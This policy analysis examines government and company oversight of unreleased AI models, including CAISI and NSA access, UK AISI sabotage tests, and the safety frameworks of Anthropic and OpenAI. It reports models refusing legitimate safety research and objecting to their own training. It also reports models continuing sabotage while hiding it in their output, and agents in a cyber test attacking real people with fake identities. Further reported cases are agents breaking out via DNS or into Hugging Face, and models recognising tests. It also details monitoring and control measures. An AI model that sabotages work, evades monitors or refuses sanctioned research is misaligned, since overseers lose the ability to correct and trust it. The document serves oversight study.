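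Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, and that the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. It isn't clear whose employees these are. If they work for the developer, the framework would restrict internal use directly and create a record that could confirm whether a company kept its promises. They more likely work for the government, because the order attaches its security and insider-risk requirements to government access. The logs would then cover what officials did with the model, but not what the company's own staff did.

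Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested records in August under the Freedom of Information Act to get the full text of the framework, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got them, without oversight by Congress or the public. CBS News confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework.

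The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over key documents. The administration withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examined the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly on national security grounds. In August, a White House official had defended the secrecy differently, telling Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast" something to everyone.

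Even without the documents, the index shows that officials were already clearing trusted partners for early access to a covered model more than a month before they finished the framework. It lists 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify these partners and date from 25 June to 17 September. But the emails concern who may receive a model as it leaves the company, and they don't show whether officials had tested it while only the developer's staff were using it.

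### The NSA's wider role

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system. His remark does not show that developers have agreed to provide this access. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing it for security. The agency is a customer as well as a tester, and according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it was already using versions of Mythos to probe the defences of American military networks.

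More recent reporting suggests that the NSA already has considerable influence. VandeHei (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 6 December 2026) reported that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he compared the system to a secret regulatory regime. He didn't name the models or his sources for this, or report when the NSA received the models or whether staff were using them. Even so, his article is the strongest public evidence that government review of unreleased models goes further than the official documents indicate.

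VandeHei also said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials found out about this internal research because the companies told them. As with OpenAI's training pause, testing a model could not confirm that the work had stopped.

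The NSA's influence may grow. President Trump has created a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported, and has chosen Jay Clayton to lead it. As director of national intelligence, Clayton oversees the NSA. VandeHei argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them, although Transformer credited CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. If more of the testing moves to the NSA, the testing will probably become more capable and less visible.

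### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. This showed how much pressure the government can put on developers under a voluntary system. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. Defense One reported that even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

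The controls came ten days after an executive order that ruled out using its section 3 as authority for a licensing requirement. They do not formally conflict with the order, because the government keeps any powers it has under other laws, including export controls. Lawfare's article called the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

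Testing seems to have played a small part in the decision. According to Transformer, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, and CAISI was only peripherally involved. The withdrawal is therefore not proof that a government test had found the models too dangerous.

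A developer that has watched this happen may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request for an unreleased model, which makes the government more likely to see some models early. But the Commerce Department used its power to cut off access to models that Anthropic had already released, not to inspect Anthropic's internal use. A company can avoid a dispute over distribution by using a model only internally.

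### Calculating the unseen time

Simple arithmetic shows how much internal use an arrangement tied to release can miss. Let D be the number of days for which staff use a model before its release, and let W be the number of days for which the government has access, ending on the day of release. The number of days on which staff use the model and no government tester has it is:

unseen days = D − W, or zero if W is larger than D

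For Mythos Preview, internal use began on 24 February 2026 and the first partners received the model on 7 April, so D was 42. The executive order did not exist yet. If it had been in force and Anthropic had given the government the full 30 days, W would have been 30 and access would have started on 8 March, 12 days after staff began using the model. The real figure may be higher or lower.

The twelve-day period is short, but it comes at the start of internal use, when a company knows least about how its new model behaves in real work. Anthropic, for example, saw some of Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour during early internal use.

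The gap grows with longer internal use. If staff use a model for 180 days, about as long as OpenAI had GPT-4 internally, and the government has access for 30 of them, it has no access for the other 150 days, or five-sixths of the total. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum. If the developer provides access only ten days before release, the period without government access rises to 170 days. If a company releases a model after 20 days of internal use and gives the government the full 30, there is no gap.

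The calculation needs two dates that companies and governments often do not publish. Outsiders cannot do it for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI has not published when internal use began. CAISI's agreements have no publicly known access period, so outsiders have to guess W for them.

A result of zero means only that a tester had some version of the model throughout the period of internal use. Staff may have been using a different version.

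A model that the company never releases has no release date to count back from. Unless the developer volunteers the model or officials persuade it to, W is zero, and the unseen time grows by a day for each day that staff keep using the model.

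## What the United Kingdom's institute can learn about internal use

Like CAISI, Britain's AISI depends on developers to supply unreleased models, but it has used some of them to study internal use directly. Its researchers simulated work inside an AI company, with the model as a research assistant, and looked for signs that it would sabotage AI safety research. A model might do this, for example, by putting subtle bugs into a monitoring system or corrupting the training data for its successor.

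### The April 2026 study

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models. Anthropic supplied pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and AISI added the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The tests used 297 scenarios, which differed in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. The model had to finish each task without human help. Other AI models graded the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed them.

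In the unprompted test, the model started from scratch, with no earlier work that pointed towards sabotage. In the continuation test, it took over a task in which sabotage had already begun. AISI used a separate model to write realistic records of an agent beginning to sabotage its work, then cut the records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own history. The tested model could then report and correct the sabotage or continue it. Something similar could happen in a company that uses several models together, if one model takes over another's unfinished work.

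| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Continued an earlier attempt | Reasoning and output disagreed when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% of inputs | 65% of cases |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Never | Not applicable |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 3% of inputs | 5–8% of cases |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% of inputs | 5–8% of cases |

The automated graders did flag a few cases of unprompted sabotage, but human reviewers put these down to the graders' mistakes.

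The last column covers cases where the model's private reasoning discussed sabotage while it presented its work as harmless. AISI didn't know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often than the older models. The 65% applies only to cases where the model continued the sabotage after inheriting a history that included reasoning about it, so the behaviour was rare across the whole test. AISI also considers the continuation test less direct evidence than the unprompted one, because a model may never inherit such a history in real work. Still, Mythos Preview did worst on this test, and Anthropic's staff were giving it more freedom than earlier models.

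### Refusals in an earlier study

AISI had developed the method in a study of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no sabotage by any of the four models. But Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to do the research. Sometimes they objected to its purpose, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. They also objected to helping with their own training, or to making broad changes without human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

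AISI's staff ran into the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception. In another case, it helped only after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered. The Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even with that explanation.

A refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because staff can see it and give the task to someone else. But refusals limit what a sabotage test can reveal, since a model that declines the work has little chance to sabotage it. In the April study, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so the absence of unprompted sabotage is somewhat stronger evidence about them than it was about Sonnet 4.5.

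### Whether the models knew they were in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To make the simulation more convincing, Souly and colleagues built on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model plays the user and makes up the responses from the tested model's tools. They studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers, and copied its tools and how it manages information.

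They then took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, ran similar tasks in the simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated version from each pair. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the surroundings were fairly convincing. But according to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, models could still reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use when asked, and all four models in the April study could do so too.

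Models often recognised the test from its sensitive subject matter. Souly and colleagues argued that this might matter less than it seems, because a model could be just as suspicious of a real task on the same subject. But they had compared the scenarios with everyday coding at AISI, not with real safety research inside Anthropic. To find out whether a model can tell a sabotage test from real safety research, AISI would probably need records of that research, which only Anthropic has.

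A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about the possibility unprompted. When the models could reason before answering, the Opus 4.5 snapshot raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so it knew less about how often that model considered whether it was being tested.

Newer models seem to act on such suspicions more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of transcripts, the auditors linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. However, cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The Institute for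 Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that test results alone are therefore a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume. This is mainly a problem for good results, because a company still has reason to worry if a model sabotages research even though it may suspect a test.

### What the simulations leave out

AISI's results show only that particular snapshots gave no sign of spontaneously sabotaging safety research in the situations AISI tried. The tests could still have missed a rare tendency. Suppose a model sabotages one task in a thousand and AISI runs each of the 297 scenarios once. The chance of seeing no sabotage is 0.999 to the power of 297, or about 74%. A company that gave the same model 10,000 such tasks could expect about ten acts of sabotage. AISI may have run its scenarios several times, which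 would improve the odds of catching sabotage, but extra runs don't help if a model misbehaves only when it is confident of escaping detection.

AISI also had to simulate Anthropic's internal deployment. Souly and colleagues based what they called a hypothetical internal version of Claude Code on the product that customers use. Anthropic's staff may give their agents permissions that AISI didn't think to include. As with any test of a model, the results don't show how heavily staff use the model, and they may not hold for later snapshots.

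AISI's simulation also lacks the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company reviews models before internal deployment, monitors internal use, and restricts what models can do with sandboxes and automated filters. If a model that attempts sabotage in the simulation also tried it at Anthropic, a monitor might catch and stop it, or might miss it. AISI would have to examine or test the real monitoring to find out.

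AISI may be able to get some of this information. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cites a September 2025 statement by Anthropic that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. That access goes well beyond testing a finished product. But the researchers were trying to get around the protections against misuse, which does not necessarily require records of how staff use a model.

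### The July 2026 testing incident

Testers who want to know what a model might do inside a company have to give it some of the freedom it would have there, which can be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been running a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

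UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

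AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so the problem was caught by its general security monitoring. AISI also acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has since begun adding live monitoring and now requires a specific reason for granting internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

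A developer could reasonably cite the incident as a reason to wait before giving AISI another powerful model. The incident is a weaker argument for keeping such models with their developers, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the same month. AISI's agents didn't try to escape their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI published its account within a week. But by AISI's own description, only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases, and a more capable model might have succeeded.

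The later investigation also helps with the problem of models that suspect they are being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that its human targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommended treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent inside a company could likewise mistake a real colleague for part of an exercise.

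### The disputes over access in September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. It had let similar American organisations test the model beforehand, but not AISI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, and there is no public evidence that the July incident influenced it. The British government replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release just the previous week. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

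AISI could still study a version of the model after its launch. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use, and according to the company's *System Card* (2026), it is the same model with tighter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But those safeguards could limit what AISI learned, and the test would come after any internal use that preceded the release.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Citing Politico, Stan (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to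 Astra, unless American testers had already finished with it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request covered models the companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

AISI had little power to object, because developers give it models voluntarily. Even a temporary delay could matter a lot for internal use. If an American review took up the last 30 days before release and AISI had to wait for it to finish, AISI could not test the model before release, however long the company's staff had been using it.

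The British government announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its pre-release access. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this, and that he was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) described the announcement as a reversal of the American move.

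Anthropic's next major release suggests that access did resume. The alignment chapter of the Mythos 5.2 system card, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on AISI's testing. AISI therefore probably received the model before its release, though not necessarily before Anthropic's staff began using it.

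## What safety frameworks promise about internal use and unreleased models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published commitments about models that only their own staff can use. The commitments are spread across several documents. Some are firm promises, while others are goals, descriptions of current practice, or recommendations to the whole industry that the company has not agreed to follow on its own. Useful points of comparison are what triggers each commitment, what the company must then do, by when, and who decides. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks, but their commitments can't be inferred from those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

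### Firm promises, goals and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fourth revision since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February. Before the rewrite, Anthropic had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise because it thought that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of competitors, from more ambitious recommendations that it will not commit to following alone.

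The policy also refers to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and can change them, although it intends to avoid lowering goals just because it has missed them.

Anthropic lists its plans and its recommendations side by side in one table, so readers can easily mistake a recommendation for a promise. For example, Anthropic recommends that a company whose models can automate research should have controls strong enough to restrain even its chief executive, but it has not promised to have such controls itself.

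OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main safety policy. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer one sets a lower threshold for harm. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the Governance Framework covers less of OpenAI's internal use. It applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

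OpenAI set out further rules in posts in August and November 2026. The August post describes what the company "now" requires, which is weaker than a promise to keep requiring it. Senior staff must review any change to the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI did not require such a review for changes to the rules in the August post.

OpenAI has promised to bring these rules into a new version of the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way and that most of the existing text dated back to 2023. The new version does not seem to have been published by early December, so version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be current. When OpenAI wrote version 2, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one, but Astra reached that level in September under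 the old text.

### Who makes the decisions

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the policy is carried out, decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate and whether its plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

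At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

Both companies therefore decide for themselves whether one of their models has triggered a commitment. Employees can report suspected violations. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review does not cover whether the result was safe.

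### Assessing capability before release

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers some systems it never means to release, including "significant agents deployed only internally", if they represent a substantial advance in capability. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. It is unclear whether the framework would have covered Internal Model 1, the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the prototype was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI might reasonably have thought that it was not a substantial advance.

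Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model, using a version that almost never refuses and the best tools available. The tests are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound. The advisory group then decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for a closer study, such as laboratory work or an attack by human experts. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will also test a snapshot of it during development. The framework doesn't specify how early this test must take place.

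Anthropic doesn't name particular tests in advance. Its most important threshold for internal use concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI research tools have plausibly caused a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

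Anthropic uses "dramatic acceleration" to mean that the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities has doubled, or that the company expects it to. It compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, which together produce a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making each researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

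Anthropic revised this threshold in July to address the case where AI tools speed up research enormously but other things slow it down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The threshold is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but it is a poor measure of how heavily a company depends on its internal models. Staff could hand over a large share of their research to AI without crossing it, as long as the models could not replace all of them.

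OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. A company whose models tripled the pace of progress could be well past Anthropic's threshold but still below OpenAI's highest one, though the two companies measure progress differently. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold when it is as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how researchers worked in 2024.

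These judgements are difficult even for people with full access to the models. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

### Safeguards during development

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model could create a new kind of danger. The basic rule is that a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, but a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. High models also need appropriate security controls during development.

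The rules for internal use of a High model depend on the area.

| Area in which the model is High | Security controls | Other safeguards that OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Against misuse, before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Against misuse, for external deployment; against misaligned behaviour by the model, for large-scale internal deployment |
| Self-improvement | Yes | None listed |

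The gap in the last row is surprising, because developers mostly speed up AI research by using models internally. Under this table, a model that meets the High standard for self-improvement needs only good security. If such a model can also carry out long sequences of dangerous actions by itself, OpenAI suggests a further report on misalignment safeguards, but only as a potential response. A model that is very good at research is also likely to be good at hacking, so the cybersecurity row may often apply too.

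That row is also uncertain because OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale". Only a few staff used Internal Model 1, so OpenAI might not have considered that use large-scale, even though those staff ran many agents at once.

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. The company could argue that this was enough, because it had set out stricter safeguards by then and had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. A critic might reply that the framework also requires extra safeguards when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach that level. OpenAI wrote the new standard and judged Astra against it in less than four weeks, between 7 August and 1 September.

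The August rules concentrate on keeping models contained. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, and it separates risky work from the internet. It designed the network controls so that breaking into one system would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also uses its own models to continually attack these barriers to look for weaknesses. The strictest requirements apply to Astra and all work related to cybersecurity.

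OpenAI has a more ambitious goal for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-backed argument that something is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear companies have to produce safety cases. But OpenAI called the full safety case "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

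OpenAI also makes an exception if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards in that area, but it must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic has no general rule that it must stop development when a model gains a dangerous capability. Its firmest promises to delay apply in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may end the delay if it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence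 that all its relevant competitors are managing these risks well, it will delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either situation applies. It needs to know what its competitors are using internally to know that it is ahead, and they have little reason to share this. One company's secrecy about its internal models can therefore weaken another company's promise to slow down.

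### Monitoring of internal agents

OpenAI's monitoring used to leave out some training and research that involved tools. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model uses tools, including in ordinary work.

The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces, which is roughly a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole session for problems such as stolen data, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that all this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

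OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps go as planned, the pause should come within about an hour of detection, but OpenAI doesn't quite guarantee either step.

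On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Detection was well within the target, but the pause seems to have come much later than the August rule called for, unless the alert had a lower priority. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

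*Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is OpenAI's newest account of its rules. As 日本時事新聞 reported, the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses, and in all internal uses that involve tools. For research, it has a central control room that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time staff take to decide to give that order. This works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop the model, and output also stops if the control room fails.

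Anthropic's plan is broader. Its measures for models that can automate research include an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. The company would keep central logs of all critical development activities and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from its published constitution, which describes how its models should behave. It would report the results, including noteworthy findings.

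If Anthropic carries out its logging plan, it will have unusually good records of how its staff use unreleased models. But the policy gives no deadline for the logs and doesn't define which activities are critical. Anthropic describes its table as an overview of plans set out more fully elsewhere, mostly in the Roadmap, and it can change the Roadmap's goals. The logging plan is therefore more than a recommendation to other companies, but weaker than Anthropic's promise to publish a report by a certain date.

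### Security of model weights

OpenAI requires many security controls for High models. Staff must use multi-factor authentication, and the company must limit, log and review their access. Other requirements include a security team on call at all hours and regular outside audits.

The OpenAI Governance Framework specifically covers the weights of unreleased models. OpenAI encrypts them in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and uses controls such as approval by more than one person. It also screens staff, watches for unusual activity and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the company added stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for Astra and similar models.

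Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing security, which it calls ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. It can change the details as long as the protection stays at least as strong. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats this standard must withstand. It reasoned that stolen weights were a less likely route to such weapons than users bypassing the safeguards, and that few employees could steal them. Even if that reasoning holds for weapons, the promise gives little assurance about the risk METR described, that employees could misuse a powerful internal model.

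Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry protect models that can automate research with much stronger security, enough to stop even attackers backed by a powerful state. Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways of achieving this. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched these projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The launch does not show that the model weights are any safer yet.

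### Limits on internal use

In November 2026, Anthropic set the clearest limit on when staff may use a new model. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. He presented the wait as an experiment, so it is a weaker commitment than a standing rule.

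Staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its first release, so a 14-day wait would have covered a third of that period. The wait would not necessarily have stopped other work. The boundary could be hard to apply, since an engineer who asks a model to fix slow training code may be doing routine maintenance, capabilities research or both.

OpenAI's limits depend on passing tests and have no fixed waiting period. According to 日本時事新聞, the company now separates research, where staff use a model in an isolated environment, from internal deployment, where they use it for ordinary work. Once deployed internally, the model can reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. OpenAI regards the move to internal deployment as a large increase in risk because a mistake can then directly affect the company's own operations.

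A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and is easy to monitor. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction, and others replay records of staff using Codex. OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyber-attacks and biological weapons to internal use as to public use. Staff who use Codex must normally switch on Auto-Review, a feature that sends potentially dangerous actions back to the user.

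This gives OpenAI's internal deployment a recognisable starting point, which could help with the problem Kwon and Casper identified of staff drifting from experiments into routine use. But a lot can still happen in the earlier research stage, sometimes on a larger scale than public use. For example, OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A limit that begins when staff start using a model for ordinary work would not have prevented that.

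Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving more of its staff access to Mythos Preview, but its scaling policy doesn't require one. Another clause may cover such reviews. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it promises either to keep following that description or to record and report any noteworthy change. Its August risk report described reviews before internal deployment, so the company should now either continue them or disclose that it has stopped. The disclosure could come months later, because Anthropic generally reports such changes in its next risk report.

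### Reporting and review

Anthropic's most specific commitment on internal use is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all its released models and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from sabotage or automated research well beyond those of the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

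Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis between reports if it determines that an internal model, even one it never intends to release, poses significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. It has 30 days from that determination to publish the analysis. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks contains a similar deadline.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, not when staff start using the model. Let T be the number of days from first internal use to the determination. The latest publication date is then:

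days of internal use before publication = T + 30

If Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Mythos Preview on 24 February, the first day of internal use, the analysis would have been due by 26 March under the current rule, 12 days before the model's limited release. If Anthropic had needed three weeks of experience with the model to reach the same conclusion, the analysis would have been due on 16 April, after the release. The policy sets no limit on how long Anthropic can take to reach such a conclusion. A model that is only somewhat more dangerous than its predecessors may not trigger an analysis at all.

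In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must review any decisions it has made since the last report to start using such models internally. It must explain how it made each decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable given what it has learned. This could be useful to outsiders, even though the account comes from the company and is published after the decisions are made.

Anthropic also says it will "work toward" regular outside review of these reports. It must arrange a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't properly judge its conclusions. Neither a heavily redacted report on a model just below the automated research threshold nor a nearly complete report on a model above it would require a review. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a public or private review at any time.

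The reviewers must have experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, reasons to be candid, and no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The Trust must approve them. They receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, although different reviewers may see different sections. They may publish their criticisms as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

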